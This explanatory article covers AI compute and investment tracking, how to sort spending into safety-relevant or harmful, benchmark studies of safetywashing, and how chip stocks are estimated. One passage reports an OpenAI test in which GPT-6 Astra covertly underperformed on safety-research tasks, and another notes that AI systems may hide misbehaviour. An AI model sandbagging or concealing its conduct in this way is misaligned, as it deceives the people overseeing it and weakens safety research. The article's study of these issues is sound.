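# Tracking which AI compute and capability investments are harmful or safety-relevant

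## What compute and investment tracking is, and why it is attempted

Compute and investment tracking is the regular collection of figures on how much computing capacity the artificial intelligence (AI) industry has, what companies spend on it, and what they use it for. In this field, "compute" means both computing capacity and the amount of calculation done with it. Research groups publish estimates, some laws require companies to report figures, and publicly traded companies disclose some of the remaining information. Much of this serves ordinary purposes, such as advising investors or planning the electricity grid. A newer and harder purpose is to work out which spending makes dangerous AI capabilities more likely and which makes AI safer.

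The newer purpose became more urgent in July 2026, when employees of AI companies published a joint statement, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted on his website. The employees wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress at the frontier. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced capabilities grow, or moving resources from risky research to other uses. It requires knowing who is running what kind of research on how many chips, and outsiders mostly lack this information.

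### How a frontier model is made

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. Laws that regulate these companies add numerical criteria to this definition. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the industry's computing capacity, covers five frontier developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

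Before training a model for release, researchers train small versions to test ideas, generate artificial training data, and train whole models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final training runs, which produce the released models, took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimated 12% and 23%. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computation than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

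The final run starts with pre-training, in which the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and sound, and the model gradually learns patterns from them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, either graphics processing units (GPUs) or tensor processing units (TPUs). Post-training then refines the model with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises the others. Developers use these methods both to improve a model's mathematics and to train it to refuse dangerous requests. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to produce a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication.

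Running the finished model is called inference. Inference is external when it serves customers and internal when the developer uses the model for its own work, such as writing code for the next one. Each question used to take little computation, but newer "reasoning" models need much more because they work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

All these stages draw on the same chips. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) builds an economic model on the fact that compute used for safety research can neither serve a customer nor advance the frontier. Gan cites Anthropic's share-offering prospectus, in which the company calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also warns there that leased infrastructure might suit its later needs poorly, so the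 pool is not perfectly flexible.

### Chips, money and use

Public discussion of AI investment often runs together the stock of chips, the yearly flow of money and the use of the chips.

Analysts measure the stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, converting each type of chip by its peak calculating speed relative to Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The working stock was smaller because chips take time to go from sale to operation. It was about 16 million if the delay is three months and about 12 million if it is six.

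The flow is largely capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, such as chips and buildings, whose cost companies charge against profit over several years. For AI it is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, led by the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Rent is also a flow. OpenAI reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025, and adding that sum to what its cloud providers paid for the hardware would count some of the same chips twice.

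Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute together had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller language-model companies and to uses such as recommending posts and advertisements.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the most of any frontier developer on the median estimate. Epoch AI thinks it split its compute that year about equally between research and inference. But OpenAI owned very little of the hardware, so it would barely appear in a register of chip owners.

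### The original case for watching compute

Most proposals in this area start from an argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024). AI development needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Compute matters a great deal because the amount used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, and performance had improved steadily with it. Compute is also the easiest of these inputs to govern because chips are physical objects with finite output, and while one user occupies a chip, another cannot. Anyone who has downloaded a dataset or a paper, by contrast, can copy it for next to nothing, so withdrawing the original has little effect.

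*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) lists four properties of compute, including that it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large-scale compute is detectable because it needs thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Compute is excludable because whoever holds the chips can cut a user off. It is quantifiable because the number of chips, their speed and the time they run give an estimate of the total computation. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion FLOP a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that it achieves 30% of this in practice. At that rate, about 39,000 H100s running for 100 days perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order (revoked in 2025) required developers to notify the government. That many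 chips is about 2% of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Finally, the chips come from few suppliers, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI supply chain, where many steps have one to three manufacturers, with nuclear trade, where each good under international control has between 6 and 59.

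Governments still rely on this argument. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds the same properties behind current policy proposals, but objects that the policies assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it. *Small models, big threats* (2026) adds that models which need little compute can also do serious harm. More importantly for tracking, Sastry and colleagues conceded that a satellite image can show where a data centre is but not which models run inside it. Learning that requires the operator to monitor its machines and report. The argument is therefore much stronger for locating capacity than for knowing how it is used.

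### Who wants the figures

Regulators want to know about a large training run before it starts, not when the model launches. Belfield describes how they might, over time, collect notices of planned runs, security details, and usage reports from the largest data centres, and use audits to check this information. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models, so it has an interest in knowing which ones are coming. Export-control officials have a narrower concern. Since October 2022 the US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and buyers have responded by smuggling chips and renting access to chips abroad. These officials need to know where particular chips are and who holds them, so Belfield proposes a registry with a unique identifier for each chip.

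In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, safety researchers Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI tools speed up safety research as much as other AI research, and whether human review is keeping pace with the work that AI systems now produce. Companies also need the answers to decide how much to invest in oversight. The researchers point out that existing data consists mainly of scores on capability tests, which do not settle either question.

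A financial supervisor would examine the debt behind the same chips to learn who loses money if demand is lower than expected, not whether the chips train a dangerous model. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes one arrangement in which a company created for the purpose borrows from investors, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments service the debt, and the racks are the collateral if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, the chip company, backs most of the loan.

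The public mostly hears about AI investment as an electricity issue. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that in June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. The total of Anthropic's spending commitments is redacted in its prospectus.

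These demands overlap less than the phrase "tracking AI investment" suggests. A register that meets the needs of export-control officers contains almost none of what Chan and colleagues ask for.

### Chips and dollars carry no label

The central difficulty is that nothing about a chip or a dollar shows whether it makes AI more dangerous or safer. Compute has no equivalent of uranium enrichment, which inspectors can measure to infer a good deal about the uranium's purpose, because bombs need much higher enrichment than power stations.

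xAI built the data centres Colossus and Colossus II in Memphis for its own models. In May 2026 SpaceX, by then xAI's owner, agreed to rent capacity in both to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to a passage from SpaceX's prospectus quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). A count of the chips in Memphis would give the same total before and after the deal, although many of them had passed from one frontier developer to a competitor.

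Spending is no easier to classify as harmful or safety-relevant. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and that less than a third of it went on serving customers. Most of the rest paid for training, research and the company's own use of its models, and Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. Any part of the rest may have paid for a stronger model or for a test that caught a fault in one.

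Full access to the company's records would help with this but would not settle it, because some capabilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both harmful and protective or ordinary purposes. An AI system that finds flaws in software, an example from Chan and colleagues, helps both the people who repair the flaws and the people who exploit them. The boundary of safety research, meaning work to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, is also disputed because, as Gan notes, legitimate safety research can advance capability too. Any scheme for sorting investments needs rules for such cases, and reasonable people will choose different ones.

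Proposals to pace AI development depend on sorting investments by whether they are harmful or safety-relevant. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggested in August 2026 that policymakers specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a numerical threshold for each. A developer that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff to new applications or to research that makes further automation safer. This is more precise than a call to slow down, but it assumes that somebody can identify the risky activities and see whether resources have moved.

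### The objection to tracking, and the reply

Even people who want this kind of preparation have doubts. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, says the pacing proposal's benefits are not certain to outweigh its downsides, especially if governments implement regulation badly.

Opponents of tracking also argue that reporting costs money and burdens an industry that has grown quickly in part because nobody needed permission to compute. Some of what a regulator might request is so secret that only a select group of a company's employees may see it, and a government office that held such details for every frontier developer would attract spies. Computing records can also expose people and firms to surveillance by revealing what they are doing. Officials who can see who has compute, and perhaps decide who gets it, may use that power against political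 opponents, and large companies may try to turn the rules against smaller rivals. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing compute, list versions of all these risks.

Their main reply is to keep the scope narrow. By their estimate, data-centre AI chips made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so rules for the largest clusters need not affect anyone's laptop, or most businesses. Belfield argues that the cost would be small compared with the cost of development, because only a few companies can attempt a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year. Inspections can also limit what an inspector learns. In one proposal, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. Chan and colleagues suggest that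 companies report confidentially and that governments might combine the figures into industry-wide totals.

The reply is convincing on cost and on the privacy of ordinary users. It is less convincing on trade secrets, because when about five companies make up the industry, each can subtract its own figures from the total and learn something about the other four. A narrow scope also does little to prevent political misuse, since a government might want to pressure exactly those few powerful companies. To guard against this, Sastry and colleagues propose statutory limits on what regulators may request, protection for whistleblowers, and judicial review. Whether these are enough depends on how far a country's courts and legislature can restrain its government.

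## Deciding which investments count as harmful or safety-relevant

Judging whether a developer spends too little on safety requires a rule for what counts as safety spending. Most proposals sort investments by purpose (safety or capabilities), by the kind of capability that results (offensive or defensive), by the activity funded, or by scale alone.

An invented example helps to compare them. Suppose a frontier developer spends $10 billion on research in one year and divides it like this:

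| Item | $ billion | What the money pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3.0 | Building new models from text, pictures and sound |
| Reinforcement learning on coding | 2.5 | Rewarding models for programs that work |
| Automated-research agents | 2.0 | AI systems that plan and run the developer's own experiments |
| Training from human feedback | 1.0 | Rewarding the answers that people prefer, including refusals |
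| Misuse classifiers | 0.5 | Programs that detect and block dangerous requests |
| Monitoring of internal agents | 0.5 | Watching the AI systems that work inside the company |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 0.3 | Testing whether models could help with hacking or bioweapons |
| Interpretability | 0.2 | Studying what happens inside a model as it produces an answer |

Real developers disclose much less detail than this.

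### Sorting by purpose

Under an intent-based rule, an investment counts as safety-relevant if the people making it intend to reduce the chance that AI causes serious harm, and as capabilities otherwise. The rule fits how companies already work, because they have safety teams, and outsiders can ask how many staff and how much compute those teams have. It also counts research as safety-relevant when nobody can measure its benefits yet, such as work on an unproven method for detecting deception.

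The safety share of the example budget depends on which investments a reader counts. A strict reader who counts only interpretability gets 2%. A reader who also counts misuse classifiers and the monitoring of internal agents gets 12%, and one who adds training from human feedback and dangerous-capability evaluations gets 25%. All three use the same spending figures and can defend their choices. The company's critics will probably quote 2% and its press office 25%. Published estimates of real developers' safety shares also depend on what the estimator counts.

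Intentions are also easy to claim. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title word to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains. Much of this can happen without anyone lying. The paper describes three ways it happens. Work by a safety team or a famous safety researcher is labelled safety research by default, even when it is close to an ordinary capabilities paper. Companies under public or regulatory pressure report safety scores that rise with capability anyway. Researchers describe their projects as safety work because that appeals to grantmakers.

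### Dual-use spending

Even when spending is labelled honestly, much of it serves both purposes. The largest disputed item in the example is training from human feedback, in which the developer collects people's judgements of a model's answers and trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This can teach a model to refuse to help build a bomb. It also teaches the model to write better code, because people prefer code that works, so a developer with no interest in safety would still pay for most of this training. Someone could count only the part that teaches refusals and honesty as safety spending, but one training run can mix all of these lessons, and then any division of the $1 billion is an accounting convention.

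Interpretability research seems more clearly aimed at safety than training from human feedback. Safety researchers hope to use it to find goals or deception that do not show in a model's output. But learning why a model fails at some kind of problem may also show researchers how to correct the failure, which makes the model more capable. A better argument for counting interpretability as safety-relevant is that a company interested only in profit would probably spend less on it. By that reasoning, spending is safety-relevant to the extent that such a company would not have paid for it. Most training from human feedback would then count as capabilities spending, and most interpretability as safety spending. However, outsiders cannot observe what a developer would have spent if it cared only about profit.

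A budget item counted as capabilities can also include safety work. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* (2026) described a pre-training method that confines a model's dual-use knowledge to particular modules, which the developer can then switch off. An accountant would enter the cost under pre-training, which all three readers of the example budget treat as capabilities.

Cyber evaluations raise a different difficulty because the capability they measure is itself hazardous. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The median run took about 15 hours and cost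 $168. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

The spending on Zero Energy clearly contributed to safety. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. But a realistic network where a computer can check whether an attack worked is also useful for training a model to hack. The same spending could therefore count as harmful or safety-relevant, depending on who has the test and how they use it. An evaluation also reduces risk only if somebody acts on the result.

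### Testing safety labels against capability

Ren and colleagues tried to identify safety research by measurement instead of by intentions. If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, a developer can improve it just by building a bigger model, so a higher score is not evidence of safety research.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks (standard tests) of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation between models, and each model's position along it became its capabilities score. In symbols, the score of model *i* is (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ, where *B* is the table of standardised results, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and PC₁ is the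 list of weights.

They scored each safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model, then calculated its Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. This correlation is 1 if the two measures rank the models in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders. They did the same with training compute in place of the capabilities score, for the 21 models whose compute they could find or estimate.

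As a guide to the results, they note that mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance tests meant to measure similar things, have a correlation of about 0.82. Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.68 on average. They treat anything below 0.40 as low. A selection of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
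|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round refusals | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's opinion back | −0.67 | −0.67 |
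| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks largely followed capability. Some properties, including sycophancy and hazardous knowledge, got worse as models became more capable, so scale alone does not make models safe.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of property. Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy on one measure and 0.96 on another, the Brier score. The Brier score is the sum of two parts. The first is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which measures calibration. The second is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence, and it shrinks as a model becomes highly accurate. A developer that reported Brier scores for successive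 models could therefore appear to make steady progress in calibration without working on it.

These results help classify the $1 billion for human feedback in the example. A higher MT-Bench score is weak evidence that the money improved safety, since larger models score higher anyway. Better resistance to jailbreaks is stronger evidence, because it did not come from greater capability.

The method has limits. A low correlation does not make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. They compare different models, so their results do not show what a particular technique does to one model. Developers with more compute may also do more safety training, so a high correlation may partly reflect safety work. And a property that improves with scale may still matter. Ren and colleagues would answer that safety researchers are scarce and should work on problems that scale will not solve.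 That is a good rule for allocating research, but using it for accounting would mean giving no credit for useful work that somebody would eventually have done for commercial reasons.

Later studies have made safety scores look less dependable as evidence of what spending achieved. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, to check whether benchmarks on the same subject ranked the models similarly. Agreement was often weak for safety subjects, which may mean that one label covers several different properties. They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a commercial model.

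In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. One of these benchmarks, R-Judge, tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on its main metric, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. The correlation between R-Judge results and scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, depended on the metric. It was 0.71 for balanced accuracy, which credits correct answers on both safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe.

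Wang and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with small samples. Among their first seven models, those that did well on one safety benchmark tended to do badly on another, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. The 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* are a larger sample, but still a small one for setting industry rules, and they date from 2024 or earlier.

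### How far experts agree

An alternative to benchmarks is to ask experts which projects are worth funding. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much safety researchers agree about this. They used a Claude model to write 135 proposals for safety experiments and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

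Baig and colleagues then compared one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. The researchers agreed 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% overall afterwards, when chance would give 50%. Agreement reached 68% only where the first researcher reported strong confidence, which was true of fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

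To build a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points, and they limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that experts agree 77% of the time. Another researcher had scored both proposals in 50 of those pairs, and agreement there was 83%. Both figures apply only to clear cases, since for an ordinary pair of proposals the first researcher's opinion barely predicted the second's.

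Recordings of the discussions help explain why. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21% they weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal, which more time might prevent. Each researcher had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* thought this was too little for a considered opinion. The ten researchers also came from only two organisations and may not represent the field.

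All the proposals were for safety research, so the study did not test whether experts can tell safety research from capabilities research, which may be easier. If experts barely agree on which of two safety projects is better, a safety share of 12% or 25% measures effort, and a bigger share does not necessarily mean more safety. AI models cannot yet settle these disagreements. The best model Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the others were close to chance.

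### Sorting by kind of capability

An analyst can look at what a technology does, in particular whether it helps attackers or defenders, instead of judging motives. Sandberg's book chapter *Differential Technology Development* traces this idea to the Mohists of ancient China, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make aggression impractical.

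Nick Bostrom set out the modern version of differential technology development in his book *Superintelligence*. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned it into a principle for research funders and regulators in *Differential technology development* (2022), published in 2024 as *Risk-sensitive innovation*. Their model is climate policy, in which governments promote low-emission technologies ahead of dirtier ones. They argue that it can be worth delaying a technology that increases risk while speeding up others that reduce it. Those others may make the risky technology safer, defend people against it, or substitute for it. In AI, for example, misuse classifiers make the technology safer, and systems that detect new pathogens are a defence.

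This works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

Biology is the most promising case. According to the Institute for Progress, developers can remove a very small fraction of the training data and get a model that lacks strong abilities in a dangerous field, such as making viruses more harmful, with no loss of unrelated skills. An analyst could then reasonably treat spending on that ability as harmful, since few customers would miss it. The institute also argues that AI helps biological attackers more than defenders, because attackers mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories and equipment. Someone who obtains the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) may be able to undo the removal by retraining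 the model on the missing data.

Software is much harder to sort. A model must be able to find a flaw before it can help repair it, so blocking the risky capability can also block the defence. Chan and colleagues argue that what matters most in such cases is whether defenders can use the capability before harmful uses spread. A developer can help by giving defenders early access to a model, but only after it has paid for the training. The same $2.5 billion of reinforcement learning on coding could therefore turn out to be defensive or offensive, depending on a later decision about release.

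Chan and colleagues give another reason to expect defences to fall behind. Safety progress is harder to measure than capability progress, partly because an AI system may hide its misbehaviour, so safety research is harder to automate.

In the example budget, misuse classifiers fairly clearly count as defensive under the rule. The rule gives little guidance on pre-training, coding and automated-research agents, which together account for $7.5 billion, because they improve general abilities that both attackers and defenders can use.

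### Sorting by activity

Under the Institute for Progress's pacing proposal, a developer that exceeded a threshold for dangerous kinds of automated AI research would have incentives to move resources elsewhere. It could spread existing AI more widely by running models for customers and building new applications. It could also invest in safety research or in society's resilience, such as better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. This approach avoids judging either motives or whole technologies.

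The institute's report sets five conditions for any early policy. It should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and avoid slowing the spread of existing AI. It should be cheap, or useful for other reasons, in case the feared risks never appear. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and it should not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

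The institute wants CAISI, the US government's evaluator of AI models, to draw up guidelines in advance, after consulting AI companies, chip suppliers and independent testers. These would cover the thresholds, the amount of human oversight that automated research needs, and the right balance between capabilities research and work on monitoring and control. They would also include a plan for moving staff and compute while keeping the companies commercially viable. The institute does not argue that anyone should move resources now.

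The main advantage of sorting by activity is that a company already knows what its computers are doing. It can use its records to distinguish pre-training from reinforcement learning and from running models for customers, and nobody has to decide whether the researchers had good intentions. In the example budget, the obvious spending to monitor is the $2 billion for automated-research agents, which is 20% of the total. A stricter regulator might add the $2.5 billion for coding, since automated research depends heavily on programming skill, and that would raise the share to 45%.

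However, the institute's example thresholds measure things other than activities: how fast models improve, whether they have a capability such as breaking a widely used encryption system or helping to produce an effective biological weapon cheaply, and whether misbehaving AI has caused a certain amount of harm in an incident. An activity-based system would therefore need evaluations and incident reports to show when a developer had crossed a threshold, and records of spending and compute to show whether it then moved its resources.

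OpenAI already uses a capability threshold of this sort. According to its system card (the company's safety report on a model), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI applied stronger safeguards in response and still released the model. Under the institute's proposal, crossing a threshold would also lead policymakers to consider moving resources away from automated research.

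The weakness of this approach is that the same activity can serve opposite purposes. The institute's own report describes a project in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. A rule that treated all automated research as risky would have discouraged this work. Exempting safety research would again require judging an activity's purpose, and the institute concedes that it may be impossible, even in principle, to verify that reinforcement learning is being used only to make a model better aligned.

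Money moved to automated safety research may also buy less than it seems to. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which the model completed about 10% of the graded items when matched tasks looked like safety research and about 16% when they looked like capabilities research.

Moving resources can also distort the safety share. Suppose the developer in the example crosses a threshold and moves $1 billion from automated-research agents to serving customers, one of the uses the institute favours. The research budget falls to $9 billion, so the three readers' estimates of the safety share rise from 2%, 12% and 25% to about 2.2%, 13.3% and 27.8%, although safety spending has not changed. If the $1 billion goes to monitoring internal agents instead, the strict reader's estimate stays at 2%, the middle reader's rises from 12%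 to 22%, and the generous reader's rises from 25% to 35%. If it goes to training from human feedback, only the generous reader's estimate changes. A regulator that wants to follow such moves needs the amount for each item, because the share alone could rise or stay the same for reasons that have little to do with safety.

### Sorting by scale

The simplest rule is to flag any investment above a set amount of money or compute, whatever its purpose. This leaves little room for argument about how to label a project, and a company gains nothing by renaming one. Outsiders also need less help from the company to apply this rule than the others, since large clusters of chips are hard to hide.

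*Safetywashing* provides some evidence that training compute is a good first guide to hazardous knowledge for a regulator that knows nothing else about a model. Among the models that Ren and colleagues tested, those trained with more compute had much more knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, with correlations of between 0.83 and 0.91 in absolute value.

Scale is a poor guide to what a developer should do differently. If the whole $10 billion in the example crosses a threshold, the $500 million for monitoring internal agents counts towards it just as the $2.5 billion for coding does, so a developer could get below the threshold by cutting its safety work. The Institute for Progress similarly objects that a proposed ban on AI data centres would slow risky research but also prevent people from using the new capacity to solve other problems. A fixed threshold also goes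 out of date quickly, because developers may be getting at least ten times more out of the same training compute each year. Scale is therefore more useful for deciding which companies to question than for deciding which of their investments are harmful.

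## Counting AI chips and estimating who uses them

A rule based on scale requires a figure for each developer's computing capacity, but most developers do not publish one, and chip makers rarely publish exact sales. Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips the makers have sold, divides those chips among owners, then estimates how much capacity each frontier developer can use. Google and Meta own most of the chips that their AI laboratories use, so an error in the sales figures carries through to the final estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing capacity, so Epoch AI starts from electrical power for them instead.

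### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (2025) covers the main AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. To estimate how many chips Nvidia sold, Epoch AI splits the AI hardware revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter among chip models, mostly based on what Nvidia tells investors about them, and divides each model's share by an estimated price.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Nvidia earns $40 billion in a quarter, $30 billion of it from one chip model. At $40,000 a chip, it would have shipped 750,000 of them. At $35,000, it would have shipped about 857,000, or 14% more, for the same revenue. The chip count is therefore less certain than the revenue, which Nvidia reports directly.

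Epoch AI converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. On 16-bit numbers it performs about 990 trillion, the figure Sastry and colleagues used. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, and Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of one.

This unit measures arithmetic and ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter a lot when a model serves users. In November 2026 the group published an index of inference performance that includes both. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year by this index, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. A tracker that used only H100-equivalents would have missed much of that growth.

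Custom chips are harder to count than Nvidia's. Google uses many of its TPUs itself, so Epoch AI's estimate relies on the revenue of Broadcom, which delivers them. For Amazon's Trainium2, Epoch AI first extrapolated about 2.5 million chips from the size of one campus, then cut the estimate to about 1.4 million in March 2026, after Amazon disclosed some volumes. The difference was roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, more than SpaceXAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. Every advanced chip needs scarce memory and packaging, which allows a partial check. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* compares how much of these components the estimated sales would have used with analysts' estimates of supply.

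Chip makers also record sales before the chips are in use, because they count a sale when they deliver the hardware, often to a company that assembles servers, and installation comes later. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters, based on limited evidence. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, reported that installation took about three months and later said it had cut this to weeks. But racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips overheated in early 2025, and many installations were delayed by months.

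Old chips cause a smaller error. The Nvidia estimates begin in 2022, and Epoch AI estimates that a chip lasts three to six years. The total therefore leaves out some older chips that still run, and may include some already retired. Sales have grown so fast that neither group can be a large part of the stock. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 came to 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of what all makers had sold by the end of 2025.

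### From chips to owners

Epoch AI divides the chips among owners using suppliers' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. It counts chips that a developer rents from a cloud company as the cloud company's. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns the most, about 5 million H100-equivalents or a quarter of the world total, but this includes chips that Google rents to competitors such as Anthropic.

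The five hyperscalers own over two-thirds of the world total. Analysts calculate a large "Other" category by subtracting the chips of owners they can identify from that total. It includes smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, businesses that buy their own chips, and national laboratories. Errors in the estimates for identified owners therefore carry over into "Other". Until April 2026, Epoch AI did not subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from this category, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

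Each figure has a 90% interval. The group runs its calculation many times, drawing each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, then discards the lowest and highest 5% of results and reports the range that remains. Two companies' intervals can overlap even when one company almost certainly owns more chips than the other. This can happen when both own mainly Nvidia chips, because an error in Nvidia's total sales moves both estimates the same way.

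### From electrical power to compute

OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The power needed for one H100-equivalent fell steeply over those years:

| End of year | Power (GW) | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 1.94 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 1.55 |
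| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 1.09 |

Newer chips do more calculation per watt. An H100 draws about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, draws about 2.09 kilowatts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, or 0.83 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The older A100 needs about 2.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

Dividing OpenAI's 1.9 GW by the 2024 ratio of 1.55 kilowatts per H100-equivalent gives about 1.22 million H100-equivalents, which is 30% too low. Even the average for the current year is a poor guide to new capacity. During 2025, OpenAI added 1.3 GW and about 1.36 million H100-equivalents, or 0.96 kilowatts per added H100-equivalent.

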